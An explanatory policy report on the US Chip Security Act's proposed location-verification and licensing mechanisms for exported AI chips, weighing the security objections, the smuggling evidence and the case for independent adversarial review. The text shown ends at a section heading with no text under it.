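# Independent adversarial review of mandated security mechanisms before they go into AI hardware

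## What the proposed chip mandates require and what adversarial review is

In an independent adversarial review, people who do not depend on the maker or sponsor of a security mechanism try to defeat the mechanism and are free to report what they find. Such review has become a policy question for AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, because the United States Congress is close to requiring security mechanisms for the chips that American firms sell abroad. A mandate is a legal requirement that a product contain a given mechanism before anyone may sell or export it.

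Earlier controls backed by governments or the law have a mixed record. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that relied on key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of the key to encrypted data so that the government can read the data. Outside researchers found a way around the chip's key escrow, and outside researchers also defeated several legally protected copy-protection schemes.

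The new controls are generally called on-chip governance features. These are functions in an AI chip's hardware, software or firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device) that let someone other than the owner check or limit where or how the chip is used. The US Congress is considering a location check for chips. Researchers have also proposed chips that would not run properly without a licence, but no bill now before Congress would require that.

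### Why Congress wants to track exported chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules apply mostly at the point of sale, when an exporter names a buyer and a destination. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the controls depend on verifying who uses a chip after the sale and detecting resale through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

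The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, is responsible for catching chip smugglers. It has very few staff and little money to trace chips through many companies and countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some controlled chips do reach China, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) cited its own and other news organisations' reporting on them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, acknowledged the smuggling before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

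The proposed remedy is location verification, meaning any method of confirming where an exported chip is. An inspector can check chips against a list of serial numbers, or a signal sent over the internet can be used to confirm a chip's location, within limits.

### How a ping-based check works

Satellite positioning is a poor way to verify an AI chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that faking a GPS position costs about $200. Satellite signals also often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Methods that infer location from internet addresses or nearby radio masts are easy to deceive too. The study favours ping-based location verification, which puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signal's round trip between them.

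The arithmetic is short. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance (km) = one-way time (ms) × 200.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. This limit defines a circle around the server. With several servers in different places, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

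The result is only an upper limit on distance. Congestion, detours and deliberate stalling all delay the reply and make the chip look farther away than it is, so an owner cannot make a distant chip look near by slowing the signal. A slow reply also proves very little, because ordinary traffic can take indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a packet (a small unit of internet data) that covered 11,050 km from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

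Checking a chip's location by its reply time is harder near borders. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the chip replies in under 6 milliseconds. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, so the limit there is 1 millisecond.

A regulator must also choose which signal speed to use in the formula. Radio signals travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. Using the radio speed gives a limit that no opponent can physically beat, but the Seoul server would then need its reply within 4 milliseconds, which many compliant chips could not manage. Based on moderate experimentation with real ping times, IAPS guesses that chips close to a landmark might fail such a test more than half the time. Assuming a lower speed reduces false alarms but also reduces security, and only an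 attempt to cheat the system would measure well how much security is lost.

Timing also measures the distance to whatever machine sent the reply, which may not be the right one. The chip must therefore prove its identity, usually by signing the server's message with a secret key stored inside it. Attestation is a fuller proof, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs that a remote party can check. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has much of what is needed. Ansari describes keys that the maker fuses into the chip, a start-up process that checks the firmware's signature, and attestation reports. If an opponent could copy the key or alter the software that uses it, the conclusion about the chip's location would be wrong even though the timing was accurate.

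IAPS thinks a software-only system is feasible and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends adding one soon, but only to show that chips are outside restricted countries. In the same study, IAPS acknowledges that moderately and highly capable opponents could still manipulate the results, and it leaves several design questions open. It is therefore arguing for a cheap deterrent that would help investigators decide where to look but would not prove where each chip is.

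### How usage licensing would work

Usage licensing is a proposed scheme in which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, digitally signed permission that must be renewed. Without a current permission, the chip would slow down or stop.

The scheme uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. A licensing authority signs permissions with a private key, and the chip carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, by the researcher James Petrie, the chip first generates a random number that the permission must match, so an old permission cannot be reused. After checking the signature, the chip adds to its usage allowance, which runs down as the chip computes. The owner must obtain a new permission before the allowance reaches zero. If the authority declines to issue one, perhaps because the chip is in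 the wrong country, the circuits that depend on the allowance stop working.

Petrie would spread thousands of these checking circuits across the chip, so that disabling one achieves little. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. A less strict variant from RAND, a US research institute, would let a chip with an expired licence keep running at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

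None of this exists as a product for AI chips. Ansari classifies hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The paper cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to be present in enough chips. Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The present bill contains no such requirement.

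### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced its own version a week later, sponsored by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Bill Huizenga's office, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*).

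Since then its supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the measure would join a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, along with one measure to limit sales of advanced chips to China and another to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. By late August all three were in the Senate's version, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

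After holding back, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal reported a day later that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. Negotiators had still not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. The Act is therefore very likely to become law, but its wording could still change.

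### What the bill would accept

The fullest recent wording is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names. Four kinds qualify:

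- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic assurances that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary considers reliable, with conditions on secure control of the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that in the Secretary's judgement can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone astray.

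The bill calls the company's assurance an "attestation", which is confusing because hardware engineers use that word for the signed statement a chip produces. An audit is not part of a chip, so the Act is a mandate in a looser sense than its name suggests. An earlier draft was narrower. The 29 August 2025 text posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have obliged the Secretary to require a mechanism "that permits location verification".

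The Commerce Department would choose among the four and could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short blog post, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, notes that the clause on audits uses the word "periodic", and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The word allows surprise visits but does not require them. A determined opponent may look for ways around non-electronic controls, such as audits, as well as electronic ones.

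The Act covers data-centre chips, except those that stay in the United States. If a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the rules may require someone to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the chip keeps working. Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", to require physical changes to hardware for location verification, or to meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. On a plain reading, this is weaker than a prohibition, because it leaves open whether the Secretary could do these things under some other authority.

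Industry is already acting ahead of the rules. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. It is unsettled whether Commerce would accept that software as one of the qualifying mechanisms.

### What counts as independent adversarial review

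The definition has three parts, and a good deal of existing practice meets one or two of them.

Independent reviewers have no stake in the result and can publish their findings without the chipmaker's permission. A university group with that freedom qualifies. A consultancy whose next contract depends on the chipmaker has a stake in the result, however honest its staff, and so does a government agency that reviews its own proposal.

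"Adversarial" means that the reviewers try to make the mechanism fail, using whatever a real opponent would use. IAPS classifies opponents on a scale borrowed from earlier work on chip governance. Minimally adversarial owners spend little on cheating and fear being caught. Covertly adversarial owners will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners, such as a hostile state, spend heavily and do not mind being caught. A location check that holds against an ordinary company could fail against an intelligence service, so a review is only informative if its readers know which kind of opponent the reviewers imitated and with what budget.

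Third, the review takes place before the mandate binds anyone, while officials can still change or drop the mechanism without having to deal with chips already in use around the world.

A red team is a group engaged to attack a system as a real opponent would, within agreed rules. Its work is adversarial by design, but its independence depends on who hired it and whether it may publish. In a closed review, selected experts see secret details and may publish only their conclusions, while in an open review anyone may examine a published design. Both kinds can be independent and adversarial. Reviewers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after an agreed time for repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

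People often propose certification as a substitute for adversarial review. In certification, an approved laboratory tests a product against a fixed standard, and the maker usually pays. The laboratory only has to determine whether the product meets the standard, so its job does not include looking for attacks that its writers did not foresee.

Public consultation is different again, and the Chip Security Act provides for plenty of it. The Secretary must consult the public and seek the views of companies, academics and experts in hardware security, among others. Those people may well spot serious weaknesses on paper. But consultation invites comments on a proposal, and nobody taking part has to obtain a working chip and try to fool it. (The bill does call for assessments of tampering, on a later timetable.)

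That leaves the maker's internal testing, which can be excellent. The maker's engineers know the design better than any outsider and may attack it just as hard. But the company decides what to test, when to stop and who hears about the result, so a legislator who has to vote on a mandate learns only what the company chooses to pass on.

### Security when the design is known

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a principle for military ciphers that security engineers still follow: a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is small, and its owner can usually replace it if it leaks. The owner cannot make a leaked design secret again, and leaks are hard to prevent because many people have to know the design and an opponent who obtains one device can take it apart to learn the design of them all.

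Ping-based verification meets this standard fairly well. It relies on the speed of light, which is public knowledge, and publishing the formula does not help smugglers. Usage licensing could also meet the standard, because the chip's public key does not need to be secret and the licensing authority keeps the private key. Ansari notes that Petrie and his colleagues recommend open-source designs for the most sensitive part of a related scheme so that the public can audit it. The principle does not require anyone to publish a design, but it implies that a mechanism is already weak if publishing its design would defeat it.

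On-chip governance has a complication that Kerckhoffs did not face. In ordinary encryption, the person who holds the device wants to protect the key. The holder of an exported AI chip may be the opponent, with years of undisturbed physical access to the chip and the secret key inside it. The damage from a successful attack depends on whether it is a copyable break, meaning one that can easily be repeated on other devices once it is found. Extracting a key compromises only one chip if every chip has its own, but a flaw in firmware that all the chips share could compromise every one of them.

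### Two ways for a control to fail

An enforcement failure is a flaw that lets a user avoid the control without weakening the user's own security. For example, a chip smuggled into a restricted country still passes its location check, and its owner's data are as safe as before.

A user-security failure is a flaw, created by the control, that exposes the device's legitimate users to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* gives the example of an attacker who uses the tracking mechanism to locate chips in sensitive government or military systems. The Center also fears that an attacker could use the mechanism to disable chips. That danger is easier to see with usage licensing, whose circuit is designed to stop the chip, than with software that only answers a timed message, though any badly written software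 can give an intruder a way in.

In the first failure, the government loses track of a chip. In the second, customers who have done nothing wrong lose their security. These customers may be in allied countries or in the United States itself, since makers would sell the same chips there, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out. A chipmaker has a strong commercial reason to look for flaws that endanger its customers. Its reason to look for flaws that let customers escape a government's control is weaker and rests mainly on legal penalties and reputation, so its internal testing is likely to be less thorough for those flaws.

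## The case against mandated controls in chips

Opponents of mandated controls worry most that the controls will make chips less secure for their users. If a government can get into a chip, they argue, other people will learn to do so too, and the chip's owner will be harmed. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025: "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Reber called building either into chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

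The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, objects to the Chip Security Act itself. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, refused to support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Much of the technical reasoning is older. In 1997 a group of cryptographers and security specialists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined government plans for access to encrypted data. When they updated the analysis a year later in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), they reported that nobody had yet published a substantive technical answer to it.

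Put together, these objections form an argument with four premises:

1. A built-in control gives attackers another way into the device.
2. If every device has the same control, one flaw or one stolen key can affect them all.
3. A flaw in hardware is hard or impossible to repair after sale.
4. Foreign buyers will distrust chips that the US government can check or switch off.

If all four premises hold, a mandate makes honest customers less safe for years and costs American firms sales. But the premises apply very differently to a location check than to a remote shut-off, which usage licensing would amount to. Reber's piece is about shut-offs and does not discuss location checks.

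### Another way into the device

Abelson and colleagues studied "key recovery", their general term for key escrow and similar schemes. Ordinary encryption provides one way to get the readable text, which is to use the user's key. Key recovery adds a second way, which the user does not control and which the designers deliberately hide from the user. Hiding it removes an important safeguard, because the user would otherwise notice misuse. Insiders can abuse the system, and the central store of keys becomes a far more valuable target for attackers than any single customer.

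Abelson and colleagues traced these risks to three government demands: covert access, universal adoption, and access at any hour (within two hours of a request, under US rules at the time). Good engineering could reduce the risks, but they were inherent in the demands.

Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap calls on a lawful order, so manufacturers build wiretap functions into telephone exchanges. In Athens, from mid-2004 to early 2005, unknown intruders used those functions to spy on the Greek government. They planted software in exchanges that Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone Greece, switched on the dormant wiretap functions and copied the calls of about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had never bought the companion program that manages and records lawful taps, so its staff had no such records to check. The operation was discovered only after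 the intruders updated their software and text messages began to fail.

The American case is less clear-cut than the one in Athens, where the intruders used the wiretap function itself to eavesdrop. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The group, which security researchers call Salt Typhoon, stole call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. It also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, which a 1994 law requires US carriers to be able to carry out. But the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and later government advisories on Chinese state hackers described known flaws in ordinary network equipment.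 The public evidence suggests that the hackers reached the wiretap information after breaking in some other way.

The Athens case strongly supports the premise for controls that can reach a customer's data and, by extension, for controls that can stop a customer's machine. A ping-based location check doesn't need either ability. The landmark server receives a signed reply and measures the delay, so an intruder who took over the server would learn roughly where chips are but would gain no access to what they compute.

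Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warns in the opinion piece *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has a similar fear about military sites. Badly written location software could also let an intruder in.

The Athens case is also a warning for domestic buyers. The Act exempts chips that stay in the United States, but if a maker ships one design everywhere and leaves the check switched off in domestic chips, American customers will still have the dormant code in their hardware, and the wiretap functions abused in Athens were dormant too. A maker could avoid this by leaving the code out of the domestic version, which is easier if the check is software.

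### One failure that affects every chip

Abelson and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a simple design in which every user's software encrypts a copy of its keys with the public key of one recovery centre. Engineers might prove this design secure under the right assumptions, yet anyone who obtains the centre's private key can unlock everything. Several commercial products of the time worked almost exactly this way. Splitting the key between two agents helps, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the system must still reassemble the pieces quickly whenever the police ask.

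Usage licensing has the same weakness. The thousands of checking circuits in Petrie's design make it hard to tamper with one chip, but all of them depend on a licensing authority. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could license smuggled chips. An attacker who kept the authority offline would be a greater threat to honest customers, whose chips would stop when their allowances ran out. Larger allowances would give the authority more time to recover, but would also let smugglers run their chips for longer.

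Reber lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as systems where such a shutdown would do harm. Many of these fall outside the present bill. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2025 draft covered data-centre processors and excluded consumer hardware and "edge" devices, which do their computing locally. That narrows the list but doesn't answer the objection, because hospitals and airports also use data centres.

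The 1998 report makes a distinction that supports the case for location checks. A certification authority vouches for the identity of whoever holds a key. If its own secret key leaks, the direct damage is that criminals can forge certificates, whereas a leak of a key-recovery agent's secrets may expose every customer's data. A chip signs a landmark's message to prove its identity, so a leak of the keys used for that proof would let smugglers fake replies and evade enforcement, but would not expose customers' data.

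A flaw in the shared location software could be worse, but AI chips already share firmware, and the maker's key for signing it is a single point of failure today. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location message would be a small change. That is partly fair, but a data centre can keep temperature readings inside its own network, whereas a location check requires the chip to reply to a server outside it.

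### Repairing a flaw after sale

Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He contrasts it with Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws disclosed by researchers in 2018, which governments and industry hurried to address. The example only partly supports his contrast, because those flaws were also in the design of the processors. Makers could not recall the world's computers, so they blocked many of the attacks with software and firmware updates, which slowed the processors somewhat, and removed some of the underlying faults only in later chips. A flaw in silicon can therefore sometimes be mitigated after the chip is sold, but only partly.

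Mistakes in a shut-off mechanism are harder to fix, because protecting the mechanism from tampering also makes it harder to update. Designers put licensing circuits in hardware so that the owner cannot alter them. If the maker could change a circuit's behaviour with an update, an owner who stole the maker's signing key could change it too.

A location check can be done in software, and supporters argue, according to CSIS, that updating drivers (the programs through which a computer operates its chips) or other software would be enough. Critics had objected that the original bill allowed six months for design changes that usually take two to three years. That objection is now much weaker because Huizenga's text allows a year and does not direct anyone to require physical changes for location verification.

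Software repairs do depend on the owner installing them, though. A company will install an update that protects its data, but a smuggler has no reason to install one that closes a loophole. The verifier could use attestation to check each chip's firmware version and reject replies from chips running old ones, but this works only while the attestation is sound. The premise is therefore a weak objection to a software location check when the concern is customers' security, and a rather stronger one when the concern is enforcement.

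### "Untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues, among other things, that the checks would not work. CSIS reports several practical reasons given by critics. Some data centres are deliberately kept offline. Large cloud companies leave some of their chips idle, so a chip's failure to respond does not prove that it was smuggled. The network of trusted servers does not exist yet. CSIS estimates that it would need 100 to 500 servers and cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, well above the IAPS estimate for a basic system.

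These difficulties are a stronger objection to relying on pings alone than to the Act, which also accepts audits and company assurances. A disconnected site could be inspected instead.

Critics also raise two tricks that mostly fail against a timing check: routing the signal through proxies, which are machines that pass on traffic for others, and adding artificial delays. Both only make a chip look farther away. A forged reply from a machine near the landmark is the greater danger.

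Hoefer's better point is that a processor's location does not show who is using it or for what. A processor in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. More testing would not fix this, because the check measures only where the processor is.

The industry's claim that these controls are infeasible has weakened. The CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and to Nvidia's own description of software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". Representative Foster says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia representatives privately told him much the same. The Fund also complains of a "Catch-22", because trade associations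 want the checks proven at global scale before anyone deploys them at that scale. But a prototype that works for a cooperative owner shows only that engineers can build the checks. It remains a serious objection that they are untested against owners who want to cheat.

### Whether foreign buyers would stay

The best-known evidence on trust comes from China. The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling it, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature (TRT World, 2025).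 Nvidia told the Associated Press, whose story CTV News ran, that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that such a summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law.

The regulator acted on a proposal in Congress, before any mandate existed, which suggests that suspicion is easy to arouse and that a maker's denial may not settle it. But Beijing also had its own reasons to act. CSIS observes that it had used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip firms, so it might well have found another complaint. China's reaction is also a poor guide to how the buyers most affected by the Act would respond, since they are in countries where the United States still wants to sell its best chips.

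There is little evidence about those buyers. The nearest parallel in the CSIS analysis is the F-35 fighter jet, whose purchase Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or abandoned, partly from concern about American control through the aircraft's software. Such control is much closer to a shut-off than to a location check, and rising costs also influenced the decisions. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a tracking mandate would give an impression of deepening US government control, although it accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify location themselves.

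Buyers may also wonder what the government will require later. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the bill would have the government study further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch or a way to slow a chip down. Under the 2025 draft, some of these could have become mandatory within two years, according to CSIS. Huizenga's text does not require a kill switch, but a foreign customer has to judge future American policy as well as the current wording.

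The sponsors expect the controls to increase sales. In a March 2026 letter that Senator Cotton's office (2026) published, they conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that better checks would let American companies sell with more confidence and "open new markets". If the US government knew where chips went, it might permit exports that it now refuses.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate. Its revenue depends partly on foreign sales, and Reber's statement appeared within days of the Chinese summons, when the company needed to reassure Chinese customers. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

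That interest matters little for the first two premises, which Abelson and colleagues reached long before companies sold AI chips. But the prediction about lost customers depends much more on the industry's word. Better evidence may come from the foreign neoclouds that must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. If they keep buying, it will be harder to argue that location checks alone drive customers away, though a check imposed by a supplier may bother them less than one imposed by the US government.

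## The case for requiring location checks now and improving them in use

Supporters of an early mandate mostly accept that a determined smuggler could fool a location check. The bill's sponsors conceded that no tool is foolproof, and IAPS expected capable opponents to manipulate some results. Supporters think a check that some smugglers can beat is still worth having if it gives investigators leads and makes smuggling more expensive. Restricted chips also keep reaching China while the government waits for a proven mechanism.

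### How many chips reach China

Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes to smuggle AI chips. These give a minimum for the amount of smuggling, but the true total is much less certain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, ranged from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

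The range is wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent is undetected. The total is twice the known amount if half is undetected, but ten times if 90 per cent is.

Trade records offer a rough cross-check. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries' customs offices classify goods. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and found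 other likely routes, including purchases by Chinese universities. The evidence of extensive smuggling is therefore strong, although no single estimate of the total deserves much confidence.

### Why a check that can be beaten might still help

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and some visits abroad. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But agents have to suspect a shipment before they hide a device in it, and the device is of little use once someone has unpacked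 the servers.

A routine location check would not depend on prior suspicion. If a chip responded too slowly or stopped responding, investigators would know which chip and which buyer to ask about. They would learn only that the chip might have moved, and would still have to find it.

The check would also force smugglers to spend money to get around it. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, argues that a mechanism is useful as long as it makes evasion more costly. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an early warning would let officials act sooner, which would raise smugglers' risk of getting caught. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter.

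The argument about cost is weakest if a single method can defeat the check on every chip. One group could find that method and sell it to other smugglers for much less than each would spend defeating the check separately. The check would then mainly catch people who had not heard of the method or could not afford it.

A location check could also affect how the chipmaker behaves. Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) that when Jensen Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, he defended the company by saying it did not know. That defence would be harder to use if the company regularly received reports of missing chips.

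Avellar stresses that verification detects violations but does not enforce anything by itself, so someone still has to follow up the leads. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar thinks would not fully close the gap in its resources. She therefore suggests that exporters or accredited outside auditors could do some of the checking, though no accreditation system exists yet.

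### The methods that CSET compared

The most thorough assessment of these checks is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections at the site;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation mechanisms, which use satellites, the layout of the networks a chip connects to, or the timing of pings.

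CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. For example, an owner could use AI to fake a video feed of a data centre, according to Avellar's guide.

Inspectors can see the hardware directly, but visits take a lot of labour. Pings can check many chips cheaply and often, but they reveal little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet switched on. Both CSET and Avellar would therefore combine the two methods, using pings to find anomalies and inspections to investigate them.

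Although ping-based checks met the criteria, CSET did not consider them trustworthy enough to recommend without reservation. Its study concludes that location verification would help enforcement, but that "significant shortcomings" limit its effectiveness and net value. The study also argues that others have paid too little attention to those shortcomings.

### What the checks would cost

CSET researchers compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

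IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* helps to explain why inspections fare worse. It estimates that, for every million chips, about 70 random inspections a month would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 a visit.

If the chance of detection is the same every month, 95 per cent over six months requires about 39 per cent a month:

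1 − (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.95.

Seventy visits can cover 39 per cent of a million chips only if the average visited site holds more than 5,000 of them. The estimate therefore depends on most chips being in large data centres, and IAPS assumes that inspectors would visit larger sites more often. A smuggler who diverted chips from small sites would have a lower than average risk of being caught.

The cost of inspections also grows with the number of chips. At the same rate, inspecting ten million chips would cost about $25 million a year. A network of landmark servers costs about the same regardless of how many chips it checks, and CSIS estimated that cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. On these figures, inspections might cost no more than pings for one million chips, but two to ten times as much for ten million. CSET also found that ping-based checks scale better as companies deploy more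 chips.

CSET's study ranks the two methods but does not establish that either is worth its cost, which the study describes as "feasible but non-trivial". A count of detected chips also leaves out smuggling that the checks would deter. Any such model also needs a figure for how often pings would catch a diverted chip, and nobody has measured that rate against smugglers who are trying to cheat. Running more scenarios shows how the result changes with the rate, but cannot establish the rate itself.

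### What Nvidia has built

There is now good evidence that companies can build these checks. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had software that could indicate which country its chips were in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately and planned to offer it as an optional update for customers. The software uses the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip processes it and can help the chip prove its identity.

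Nvidia presented the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their chips. It also said it planned to publish the source code of the agent, the program that customers install on their machines. The code would let outsiders check what the agent collects and sends, but it would not show how the chip's firmware behaves, and a location check also depends on that firmware.

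Nvidia says the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors by 30 November 2026. That is a large deployment for a new tool, but Tavenner cites an estimate that more than four times as many chips have been smuggled. The software will become less voluntary because Nvidia has decided to require it for cloud firms outside the United States. The company says it will also continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

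Representative Bill Foster's fuller account of the private exchange mentioned earlier is weaker evidence. Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, as Newsroom America relayed. Foster's account is consistent with what Nvidia has since deployed, so the case for feasibility no longer depends on his word.

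Foster also said he intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Critics who expect a location check to lead to tighter controls can cite that plan.

Some of the companies that vouch for the technology want to sell it. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, published in February 2026 by the American Security Fund and the location-technology firm GeoComply, urges Congress to pass the Act and predicts that location verification would probably become the main monitoring technique. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* is a sales page for the same kind of service. GeoComply's assurances that the technology is ready deserve the same caution as Nvidia's warnings about lost customers. CSET and IAPS, research organisations with no such product to sell, are more guarded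 about what the checks can do.

### Starting with a loose requirement

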